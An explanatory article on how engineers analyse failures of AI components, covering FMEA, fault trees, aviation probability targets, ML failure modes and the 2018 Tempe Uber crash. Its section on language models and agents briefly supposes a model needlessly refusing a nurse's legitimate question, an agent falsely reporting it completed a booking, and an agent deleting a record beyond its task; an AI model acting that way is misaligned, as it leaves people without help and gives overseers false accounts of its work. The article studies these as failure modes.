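# How AI Components Fail at Their Function, and How Likely Each Failure Is

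## How a safety analysis describes failure and uses probability

A safety analysis is a systematic study of how a technical system could hurt people. Engineers list the ways each part can fail, trace how each failure would affect the rest of the system, and estimate how often each failure will happen. The aviation, rail, car and medical device industries each have their own version of the procedure. Engineers first developed these methods for physical parts such as valves and relays, and later extended them to software written by programmers. Today the methods also have to cover learned components, each of which consists of a model trained on data and the processing before and after that model. Examples include the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images and a language model that summarises patient records.

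### From function to harm

Airfields put up no-entry signs where aircraft on the ground must not go, such as a taxiway meant for traffic in the other direction. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analysed a system that warns pilots of these signs. A camera films the scene ahead, a neural network (a common type of trained model) checks each image for a sign, and a controller alerts the crew once the network has found a sign in enough images. Pai adapted the design from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, a 2024 case study by Dmitriev, Rhein, Beller and colleagues.

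The analysis starts from the component's *function*, meaning what it is there to do. Here, the function is to confirm every no-entry sign ahead early enough for the aircraft to stop. By Pai's figures, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. A sign that comes into range at 85 metres therefore leaves little more than a second for the alert, and a correct answer after that is too late to fulfil the function.

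A *failure* is an event in which the component does not do what its function requires. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for large aircraft, uses the term for both loss of function and malfunction. A *failure mode* is the form a failure takes, as seen from outside the component. For example, the sign detector can produce no output, confirm a sign too late, miss it, or report a sign where none exists. Each mode has one or more *causes*. A missed sign might result from a dirty lens, low sun, or a training set with too few snow-covered signs.

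The immediate *effect* of a missed sign is that the crew gets no alert. The *hazard*, which aviation documents call a "failure condition", is the resulting state of the whole system. Here, the aircraft is rolling towards a closed area and the crew does not know it. *Harm* follows only if the crew also overlooks the sign and something is in the way. The earlier case study rated the hazard as minor, and Pai kept that rating because the pilots' own lookout remains the main protection. The same missed sign would be far more serious on an aircraft with nobody in the cockpit.

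Some of these words have other meanings in related fields. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and the car industry, calls the cause of a failure a "fault" and the faulty internal state it produces an "error". In machine learning, "error" usually means a wrong prediction.

### Working upwards: failure mode and effects analysis

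Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, follows the chain from the bottom up. The analyst takes one part at a time, asks how it can fail, and fills in a table row for each answer. In the form common in manufacturing, each row also has three ratings, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect is, and occurrence is how often the cause or failure mode will arise. A higher detection rating means existing checks are less likely to catch the problem in time, and 10 means they would almost certainly miss it. Here is a row for the camera's power supply, with ratings invented for illustration.

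| Part and function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply: feeds the camera | No output voltage | Worn-out capacitor | No images; a warning light comes on and the crew taxis without the aid | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Many teams multiply the three ratings, which gives 24 here, and deal with the highest products first. The product only ranks the rows. It is not a probability, and a product of 48 does not mean a row is twice as dangerous.

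The quality of an FMEA is limited by its list of failure modes. The FAA acknowledges that analysts can't examine a modern microchip part by part, so they describe such units by function instead. It also warns that an FMEA usually captures only the dominant modes. Its example of a missed mode is an intermittent short circuit in a monitored signal, which can prevent the monitor from detecting the fault.

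### Working downwards: fault trees

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst puts the hazard at the top, asks what could cause it, and repeats the question for each cause until reaching failures of individual parts. Branches join at either an OR gate, which means any one of the events below is enough to cause the event above, or an AND gate, which means all of them must happen.

Suppose that on a given flight the camera has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, and the display that shows the alert has a 3 in 100,000 chance. Either failure alone removes the warning, so they meet at an OR gate:

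P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term is tiny when both probabilities are small, so analysts drop it and add the other two, which gives 4 in 100,000. This shortcut is safe because it can only make the estimate too high.

Now fit a second, identical camera, so that the system loses its picture only if both fail. That is an AND gate:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has failed)

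If the two failures are independent, the second factor is also 1 in 100,000 and the product is 1 in 10 billion. But suppose that one camera failure in twenty has a cause that disables both cameras, such as ice or a shared cable. The chance of losing both is then about 1 in 2 million, which is 5,000 times higher. Treating failures as independent when they share causes makes the estimate too low, and the error can't be detected from the arithmetic alone.

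This is why the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Its list of possible common causes includes loss of power, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in requirements or design.

One of the FAA's worked examples shows where the numbers at the bottom of a tree come from. The first part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) per hour, so its probability of failing during a 2.5-hour flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The second part fails at a rate of 4 per million hours, but its failure can go unnoticed for up to 1,000 hours, so the probability that it has already failed can reach 4 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, chance per flight that both parts have failed. The FAA's criteria still reject the pair because they cap the probability of the hidden failure at 1 in 1,000.

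### Per hour, per demand, per input

A failure probability means little without its unit. A power supply works continuously, so engineers count its failures per hour. An airbag has to act only when it is needed, so the natural unit is failures per demand. People testing a trained model usually count wrong answers per input, such as an image.

Multiplying a failure rate per hour by the number of hours gives the approximate probability of failure over that period. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour gives 4 × 10⁻⁵ over a four-hour flight. This approximation works only when the product is small. The exact probability for a constant rate λ over a time t is 1 − e^(−λt). At the same rate over 200,000 hours, multiplication gives 2, which is impossible for a probability, while the exact formula gives 0.86.

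Multiplying the probability of failure per demand by the number of demands per hour gives the failure rate per hour. Pai assumed two no-entry signs per flight and an average flight of four hours. If the system missed one sign in 10,000, it would miss 2 × 10⁻⁴ signs per flight, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. For a hazard that exists only while taxiing, however, the FAA requires manufacturers to divide the per-flight figure by one hour, whatever the length of the flight, so that the risk is not averaged over hours of cruising. The result is then 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. Two analysts could therefore start from the same miss rate and report results that differ by a factor of four.

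Converting a failure rate per image into a failure rate per sign takes more than multiplication. In Pai's design, the system still confirms a sign if the network misses it in six of twelve successive images, so the failure rate per sign can be far lower than the failure rate per image. How much lower depends on whether the misses are independent, and they may not be, because successive images of the same sign look much alike.

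### How low is low enough

A safety target sets the highest probability that a hazard may have, and it falls as severity rises. For large civil aircraft the FAA uses these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
| Major | Much more work for the crew; possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
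| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) |

The last figure comes from rough estimates that British authorities made when they certified Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. That allowed one severe accident per 10 million hours from all system failures together. Adding up the risk from every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion hours. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service.

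The FAA has never accepted a calculated probability as sufficient by itself. It prohibits any single failure from being catastrophic, however improbable that failure is calculated to be, and it does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience suggests that the event can happen. It requires no calculation for failures with minor effects.

Other industries sometimes set the target by comparison. Delseny and colleagues report that French rail practice accepts a new system if it adds no risk compared with a similar existing one. The road-vehicle standard for "safety of the intended functionality" includes a similar example for automatic emergency braking, in which the hazardous event must occur less often than rear-end collisions do among cars without the system.

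### Random and systematic failures

These calculations need failure rates, which engineers can estimate for hardware. Random hardware failures happen when parts wear out, crack or corrode. The timing of each failure is unpredictable, but a large population of parts fails at a regular rate. If 12 power supplies fail in 3 million hours of combined service, the rate is 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The FAA wants the steady rate from the middle of a part's life, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in.

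A systematic failure comes from a flaw in the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures. If a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus sign, every copy of the program has the flaw and will fail whenever the conditions that expose it occur. The program does not wear out with use, and running a second copy as a backup gives no protection against the flaw. Under the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, as Delseny and colleagues quote it, only a change to the design, the process or the documentation can remove such a failure.

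Nobody had a convincing way to measure a rate for mistakes of this kind, so regulators grade the rigour of the development work instead. The worse the possible effect, the more reviewing, testing and tracing of requirements they demand. These grades are called *assurance levels*. In *Case Study*, a set of slides from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics, they run from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no safety effect.

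The level depends on the use, so the same technology can need different levels. The Munich slides give the example of three uses of airfield-sign recognition, all built on the same kind of neural network. The system needs level D if it only announces signs to a pilot who stays in charge, level C if it can also make an emergency stop that the pilot can override, and level A or B if it guides an aircraft with no pilot. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes the step up to level C, which relied partly on safeguards in the architecture around the network.

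An assurance level expresses confidence that the developers have found and fixed their mistakes, not a probability of failure. No formula converts "level C" into failures per hour, so aviation fault trees by convention leave out errors in ordinary software, as Pai notes. Pai departed from this convention by giving the learned sign detector a probability in the tree, and engineers still argue about doing so.

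### What a trained model is

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often millions, called parameters. Developers collect examples, such as airfield images labelled "sign" or "no sign", and a training program adjusts the parameters until the model's answers match most of the labels. In many safety applications, developers then freeze the parameters, so the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. Reviewers can't check a trained model against its requirements line by line, as they can with written code, because no line in it defines a no-entry sign. According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, data specify what the component should do, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible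 input. For inputs not among the examples, developers have to trust that the model will give similar answers to similar inputs.

Designers can at least limit the inputs. The *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions in which the component is meant to work. The National Academies give the example of a driving system designed only for motorways, in daylight and good weather. Such a system should refuse to operate outside those conditions, so it needs a way to detect its location and the weather. Satellite positioning can provide the location, but recognising fog may require a camera and another trained model, which will sometimes be wrong as well.

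## The ways an AI component fails or partly fails at its function

A learned component can fail in many more ways than a power supply, which has only a few failure modes that engineers have known for decades. A learned component also often keeps sending output on schedule and in the right format while it is failing. Anyone filling in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for such a component needs a list of failure modes to work through.

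Car makers commonly take their list of failure modes from a 2019 handbook by two industry associations, the American AIAG and the German VDA. It lists seven modes, in which a function is missing, partial, degraded, intermittent, delayed, excessive or unintended. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) examined how well these modes fit systems that contain AI in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*. Each mode describes a function rather than a part, so the modes apply to a neural network as well as a brake pump. The list still needs some changes for learned components, most importantly a separate mode for wrong output.

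### The failure modes one by one

*No output* means nothing usable arrives. The program that runs the neural network may have crashed, or a filter may have rejected the camera image before it reached the network.

*Partial output* covers only some of what the function requires. For example, a model that marks tumours on a scan outlines only one of the two present, or a summary of a patient's record leaves out the allergies. The output that is given can still be entirely correct.

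*Degraded quality* means that the full output arrives but is less accurate than the function needs. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway. In tests on simulated images, the network's squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud. In the AIAG and VDA handbook, "degraded" refers only to performance that declines over time, for instance as dirt builds up on a lens.

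*Intermittent output* stops and restarts while it is still needed. For example, a detector finds a cyclist in one image, misses them in the next two and then finds them again. Each gap may last only a tenth of a second, but software that calculates speed from successive positions may have to start over each time.

*Late output* is correct but arrives too late to be useful, like an airfield-sign alert that reaches the crew when the aircraft can no longer stop. *Frozen output* is a related problem that is harder to spot. The component keeps sending its last value after the true value has changed, so the reported gap stays at 40 metres as the car gets closer.

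*Wrong output* arrives on time and in the right format, but its content is false. For example, the software outputs a speed limit of 80 when the sign shows 30. One type is the handbook's "exceeding function", in which a component delivers more than the accepted maximum.

*Output when none is wanted* is a response to something that is absent or needs no response. For example, a car brakes hard for the shadow of a bridge.

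*Unintended function* means that the component does something outside its specification. For example, a program meant to sort incoming email also answers some of it. The handbook puts this in the same category as unwanted output, but the remedies differ. Developers can often reduce unwanted output by requiring stronger evidence before the component responds. They have to address an unintended function by restricting what the component can do.

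### The same modes in different tasks

A component that finds objects can miss an object (no output), report one that isn't there (output when none is wanted), or report one in the wrong place (wrong output). If a pedestrian is standing in the road but the software places them a metre to the left, on the pavement, the car may not slow down. A test that checks only whether the software found the pedestrian would count this as a success.

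Many components produce several outputs at once, and each can fail separately. Campean and colleagues analysed a camera system that reads speed-limit signs for a car's cruise control. The system has to report the limit, which is one of a fixed set of values, and the distance to the sign, which can be any number of metres. It must also finish processing each image before the next one arrives. They found that drivers of real cars with this feature complain of harsh braking after the software reads too low a limit, and of missed signs, which leave the car speeding.

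A component that estimates a quantity can be biased, meaning that it repeatedly errs in the same direction, or it can drift, meaning that its error grows. Averaging successive estimates reduces random error but not bias. An estimate can also have the wrong sign. If an aircraft is three metres left of the centreline but the component estimates that it is three metres right, the aircraft will steer further left.

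Components that act on the world fail through unsafe control actions. *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis*, by Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues, summarises the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's scheme for classifying these failures. A controller can omit a necessary action, take an unsafe one, act too early, too late or in the wrong order, or hold an action for too short or too long a time. For example, software that brakes at the right moment but releases the brake a second too soon has held the action for too short a time.

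### Language models and agents

A language model can fail in several of these ways within one short document. Suppose a hospital uses a model to list the medicines a patient should take after going home. If the list leaves out a drug, the output is partial. If it includes a drug that no doctor prescribed, the model has fabricated content, often called "hallucination". A dose of 50 milligrams instead of 5 is a wrong value, and a list copied from the patient's previous stay is out of date, like a frozen sensor reading. The list could look equally tidy whichever of these errors it contained.

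A needless refusal occurs when a model declines to answer a legitimate request, such as a nurse's question about how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. For the nurse, this is equivalent to no output, but a monitor that checks only whether the model returned text would record a normal response. In another setting, the same refusal could be what the developers intended, so an analyst can't identify failures without first stating the component's function.

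An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser, files or a booking system to carry out a task in many steps, which makes partial failure more serious. Suppose a clinic asks an agent to move a patient's appointment. The agent cancels the old appointment, runs into an error on the booking page and abandons the task. The patient now has no appointment and would have been better off if the agent had never started. If the agent also reports that it moved the appointment, that wrong output hides the partial failure.

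Agents can also act beyond their task. While moving the appointment, the agent might delete another one because it looks like a duplicate. A test that checks only whether the new appointment exists would miss this failure. Such failures are also hard to enter in an FMEA beforehand, because an agent with general tools can take more actions than anyone could list. Analysts can cover more of them by writing a row for each type of action the tools permit, such as deleting a record, sending a message or spending money.

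### What the published lists add

Campean and colleagues tie the failure modes to the type of output, which is their main contribution. A continuous output such as distance can be slightly off, badly off or steadily worsening. A category such as "speed limit 50" is either right or wrong, so they drop the degraded and exceeding modes for it. They also add an eighth mode, early function, for output that comes too soon. Without it, one team might classify such output as intermittent and another as unintended, and the two teams' FMEAs would not match.

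The scheme classes a misread speed limit that arrives on time as "partial function", although showing a driver 80 instead of 30 is worse than giving incomplete information. The evidence is also limited to the speed-sign example, analysed on paper without assuming any particular design.

Thieme and colleagues give a far more detailed list, which combines the failure modes from eight earlier publications. They sort the modes into four groups, covering the function itself, its interaction with other functions, timing and values. The abstract gives 29 modes, but the tables list 28. Some of the most useful are failures in the checks around a component, such as accepting an incorrect value as correct or failing to handle a detected error.

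Applying such a detailed list takes work. Thieme and colleagues tried it on a program of about 1,000 lines that helps people steer an underwater robot away from obstacles. For the single function that fetches data, they wrote down 36 possible failures and left out others for brevity. In one, the output freezes at "no obstacles" while an object lies to the robot's left. The list also reflects its sources, the eight publications from 2002 to 2014 on conventional software. It divides incorrect values into too high, too low, inverted and zero, which suits a distance but is little help when the software labels a bicycle as a car.

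By contrast, ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), a guide for European space projects, gives a very short list. A component can fail to perform its function, perform it wrongly or perform it at the wrong time. The remaining entries concern input and output data, which can be too much, too little, incorrect, out of range or of the wrong type. Engineers can go through this list before anyone has chosen a model, because it doesn't refer to the model's internal workings. But as a result, "performed wrongly" covers nearly everything that makes learned components difficult. A project could reasonably start with the ECSS list and use the longer one later, when it knows which programs will exchange data with the model.

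### When an error becomes a hazard

These lists describe a component's outputs. The harm those outputs cause depends on the rest of the system, and some outputs contribute to a hazard without counting as failures. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) builds its classification around this possibility. It distinguishes between the amount of error that developers still regard as accurate, the amount that the requirements allow, and the amount at which the system becomes unsafe.

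A hypothetical example shows why these limits differ. Suppose a camera estimates a car's distance from the edge of its lane, and the requirements allow an error of 20 centimetres. An error of 30 centimetres on a wide, empty road breaks the requirement but endangers nobody. On a narrow bridge with a lorry alongside, even a permitted error of 15 centimetres could cause a collision.

Smith and colleagues sort hazardous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether developers could have expected them from the requirements and earlier tests. This gives four "hazard contribution modes", each with an example:

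| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A camera correctly measures the distance to old lane markings that no longer apply | Small sensor errors add up, and the lane edge seems farther away than it is |
| Unexpected | A drone banks left to avoid a collision, which training rewarded, when the rules of the air require a turn to the right | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

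Whether the old lane markings count as an accurate case depends on the standard of comparison. The camera gives the correct distance to the painted line, but this is not the distance to the edge of the current lane. The category is most useful as a warning that a model can match all its labels and still put a car in the wrong place. Smith and colleagues concede that expected and unexpected modes have similar effects and overlapping causes, but separate them because the remedies differ. Developers can use the training data to prepare for expected problems, but need safeguards during operation to catch unexpected ones.

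The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. The ECSS handbook gives the example of software that estimates a lander's distance from the Moon's surface to determine when the engines fire. If the estimate is too high, they fire late and the lander crashes. If it is too low by the same amount, they fire early and burn extra fuel, which the mission may be able to spare. Both mistakes would count equally in a figure for average error.

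The effect of an error also depends on how the output is used. If a car misreads a motorway's speed limit as 30 and only displays it, the driver will probably ignore it. If the cruise control acts on the same misreading, the car may brake sharply in fast traffic.

### From the aircraft down to the neural network

In a report the FAA published in July 2026, Paul and colleagues trace failures through every level of a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras, on the nose and the two wings, feed three separate perception units. Each unit has a filter that rejects unsuitable images and a neural network that outputs the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between the aircraft and that line. A flight management computer combines the results and sends commands to the autopilot. Because a failure could destroy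 the aircraft, they assumed the strictest assurance level, A.

Their failure tables contain two entries for each level, one for lost output and one for misleading output:

| Level | Lost | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No steering along the runway | Incorrect steering |
| The three perception units together | No position data from any unit | Dangerously misleading position data |
| One neural network with its filter | The filter blocks images unlike the training data, so the network produces nothing | The network gives wrong numbers for an image with noise, tilt or stretching |

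A failure in one row can cause the failure in the row above. For example, a wrong number from a network can cause the flight computer to steer the aircraft off the centreline. Paul and colleagues say that the list of failure conditions is incomplete.

Failure is hard to define for the bottom row. No neural network is right every time, so an occasional wrong answer to an unfamiliar image is normal behaviour and, in that sense, not a failure. Paul and colleagues count any behaviour of the network that can lead to a failure at a higher level as a failure of the network, even if the network is as accurate as its developers promised.

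They rated the lost and misleading outcomes in the upper two rows as equally catastrophic, but the rest of the system can respond more easily to a lost output. If one unit stops sending output, the flight computer can detect the gap and rely on the other two. A wrong number is harder to detect because it can look plausible. A range check would reject a sideways distance of 400 metres on a runway 45 metres wide, but it would accept "3 metres left" when the aircraft is 3 metres right. Paul and colleagues point out that the unit can't catch such an error by itself, because it has no information beyond the data used to develop it.

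They therefore compare the units with one another. The flight computer must announce a failure when all three disagree for ten successive cycles. Paul and colleagues present this as a simple illustration, and it would not be enough in practice. Two units could agree on a wrong position. At an assumed ten cycles per second, an aircraft rolling at 50 metres per second would travel 50 metres before the announcement. Without a pilot, the announcement helps only if another system can take over the steering.

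When the filter in each unit blocks an image, it replaces a possibly wrong output with a missing one. This is worthwhile when a pilot or a second unit can take over, but a filter that is too strict could leave a landing aircraft with no position data. Similarly, a language model that declines to answer more readily may fabricate less, but it will also refuse more questions it could have answered correctly.

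People have the same difficulty as the flight computer. A doctor notices at once when a patient summary is missing, but can find an invented allergy in a finished summary only by going back through the records, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the car's data that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, and tracked her until the collision. The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

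| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
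| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The software used an object's past positions and a goal based on its class to predict where it would go. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. Objects classified as unknown had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its past positions, so it lost the evidence that the woman was moving sideways across the road. It could sometimes predict that a person would cross the road outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

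This was a partial failure, because detection worked throughout. In FMEA terms, the classification was wrong and kept changing, which led to wrong path predictions. These made the emergency response late.

Uber's braking rules then removed most of the benefit of that response. The engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they had the software hold off braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

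The lost time mattered because the software could decelerate at no more than 7 metres per second squared and had to build up to that rate over 1.4 seconds. From 20 metres per second, roughly the car's speed, stopping takes about 42 metres, with 26 covered during the build-up and 16 at full braking. The car was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that the supposed bicycle would stay in the next lane. At 1.2 seconds, the car had about 22 metres left, too little to stop.

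The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system while distracted by a mobile phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when the object's class changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

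The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results may be too favourable. They still suggest that if the two systems could have worked together, the woman might have survived despite the classification errors in Uber's software.

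## What causes a learned component to fail, and under which conditions

Uber's software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's classification. This could go unnoticed as long as classifications stayed stable, but it became dangerous in Tempe, when the software kept reclassifying the woman with the bicycle.

Many failures of learned components follow the same sequence. A weakness enters during specification, data collection, labelling, training or deployment. It has no effect until a *triggering condition* arises in use, meaning a circumstance in the world that exposes the weakness. The model then makes an error, which the rest of the system either absorbs or passes on.

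### From weakness to failure

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adapted this sequence from one that engineers already used for conventional computer systems, in which a fault leads to an erroneous state, which leads to a failure. For a trained model, Burton replaced the fault with an "insufficiency", a lasting limitation such as poor performance on unfamiliar images. The insufficiency comes from the training data or the model's design. When certain inputs expose it, the model gives a wrong output.

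Finally, whether a model's error causes a failure depends on the processing that follows the model. Burton counts a safety-related failure only when this processing does not compensate for the error well enough and an unsafe action could follow. A network can therefore miss a pedestrian in one image without causing a failure, because tracking software can fill the gap from the images before and after. Scattered errors are easier to filter out than consecutive ones. False alarms are also easier to catch than misses, because software can check a reported pedestrian against the radar but has no report to check when the network misses one.

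Burton writes the safety requirement as a contract:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A(i) means that the input meets the assumptions about where and how the system operates. M(i) is the component's output, and G is the guarantee that this output must satisfy, for instance that a reported position is accurate enough to avoid a collision. Nobody can prove this for every possible road scene. Developers instead have to show that the guarantee holds for a large enough share of inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. Grouping the inputs by condition gives the opposite quantity, the probability of failure:

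P(failure) = sum over all conditions of P(condition) × P(failure, given that condition)

Suppose the sun is low behind 1 pedestrian in 100, and a detector misses 1 in 50 of those pedestrians. Low sun then contributes 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per pedestrian. In a place where the sun is low behind 1 pedestrian in 10, low sun contributes 2 × 10⁻³ with the same detector. Burton acknowledges that nobody can fully describe how often each input occurs in something as complex as road traffic, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

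The causal model also shows where engineers can intervene. Better training data can remove a cause before the model goes into use, while checks during operation can stop an error from spreading. Burton tried this on a pedestrian detector, listing causes and countermeasures for each type of error. For pedestrians missed because the model generalises poorly, the countermeasures are a more balanced training set and a comparison with other sensors. The list includes no check during operation for wrong classifications, so developers would have to prevent them in design. It also contains no failure rates, so it can't show which cause deserves the most effort. A later paper, *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), recommends causal models of the environment as well as the system, to support firmer claims that the safety requirements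 are complete.

### Where the weaknesses come from

An *incomplete specification* leaves the right answer undecided for some inputs. Burton's example is the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road", which doesn't define a pedestrian or specify how far away or how well hidden a person must be for a miss to be acceptable. The right answer for someone pushing a bicycle is also undecided if nobody has settled whether that person is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

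*Gaps in the data* cause errors that training often doesn't correct, because training usually reduces the average error, and rare cases barely affect an average. If 20 of 100,000 pedestrians in a training set use wheelchairs, a model that misses all 20 loses only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. The loss would be just as small on a test set with the same proportions, so overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

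*Wrong labels* do the most damage when they are consistent. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, though they can still make the model's answers less precise. But if the people labelling street images routinely skip pedestrians more than half hidden behind parked cars, the model learns to ignore these pedestrians too. If the same people label the test images, each miss will count as a correct answer.

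A model can also rely on *incidental cues*, features that accompany the right answer in the training data without being part of it. If most pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings, the model may learn to respond partly to the stripes. It could then report people on empty crossings and miss people elsewhere. Training on more images from the same streets would reinforce this reliance on the stripes, because those images would contain the same pattern.

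*Fragility to small changes* arises because a model combines many input values, so small changes to each can add up. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by 0.01 mostly cancels out, and typically changes the total by about 0.01. If every pixel instead moves by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 1. An image with a score of 0.8 would drop to −0.2, and the model would no longer report the pedestrian, although a person might see no difference between the two images. Attackers can search for such changes. Rain, blur and sensor noise rarely move the pixels in such a harmful combination of directions, but they can move them much further.

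Inputs *outside the operational design domain* are a problem because a model normally produces an answer for any image, suitable or not. EASA, the European aviation regulator, lists sensor faults and changes in operating conditions among the causes of such inputs in its concept paper on machine learning applications. It expects developers to monitor for these inputs. Monitoring can be simple when there are only a few numerical inputs, such as air temperature, but the limits of acceptable images are much harder to define.

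Finally, *faults in the hardware or pipeline* can spoil the output of a good model. Computers commonly store a parameter as 32 binary digits. If a memory fault flips the least significant digit of a parameter of 0.5, the value changes by about 0.00000006. If the fault flips the most significant digit of the exponent, the value becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could make every later calculation useless. Programming mistakes in the surrounding software, such as swapping the red and blue channels of every image, can also spoil the output. Burton leaves faults in the hardware and software that run the model to the established safety standards, which engineers wrote with such faults in mind.

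### Hazards with nothing broken

The car industry's established safety standard, ISO 26262, covers random hardware failures and systematic failures in electronics and software. It assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended, which is doubtful for a function that depends on recognising its surroundings. A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), therefore covers the remaining hazards. Its introduction specifically names machine learning as a technology to which these hazards are relevant.

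ISO 21448 centres on *functional insufficiency*, which has two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or flaw in what developers asked for, such as an incomplete rule for how far a car should stay behind the one in front. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a sensor with too short a range. In one of the standard's examples, emergency braking software on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, even though no part of the car is broken. The software's limited accuracy is the insufficiency, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

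ISO acknowledges that these insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, but treats them separately because their remedies differ. To address an insufficiency, developers may have to restrict where the function operates or improve a sensor, rather than correct a departure from the design.

Some insufficiencies cause hazardous behaviour alone, and others do so only in combination. The standard gives the example of a motorway assistant that steers while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if one condition makes the car steer wrongly, another stops the camera from noticing an inattentive driver, and the driver is in fact inattentive. People can also create a triggering condition, for example by switching on a motorway function in a city, where the car fails to react to a stop sign.

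Under the ISO standard, a weakness is a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or leaves the system unable to handle foreseeable misuse. Until someone shows that it does, analysts can call it a "potential functional insufficiency". An analyst's list contains only the weaknesses that people have found or thought of, and the standard has separate steps for searching for unknown hazardous scenarios. A second edition of the standard had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026, according to ISO's project listing.

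### Are some components irrelevant to safety?

The two road-vehicle standards cover different causes, so a component can look harmless under one and dangerous under the other. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (exposure), and by how easily people can avoid harm (controllability). Together, these ratings give a level from A to D, where D is the strictest, unlike in aviation, where A is. Combinations below A get the label QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary quality control is enough.

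*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers wrongly read QM (quality management) as "irrelevant to safety" and skip the analysis that ISO 21448 requires. In the paper's example, a car lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, and its perception software has to determine whether the car is on a suitable road. On an ordinary road close to a motorway, the software wrongly places the car on the motorway, and the driver is offered hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car calculates a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

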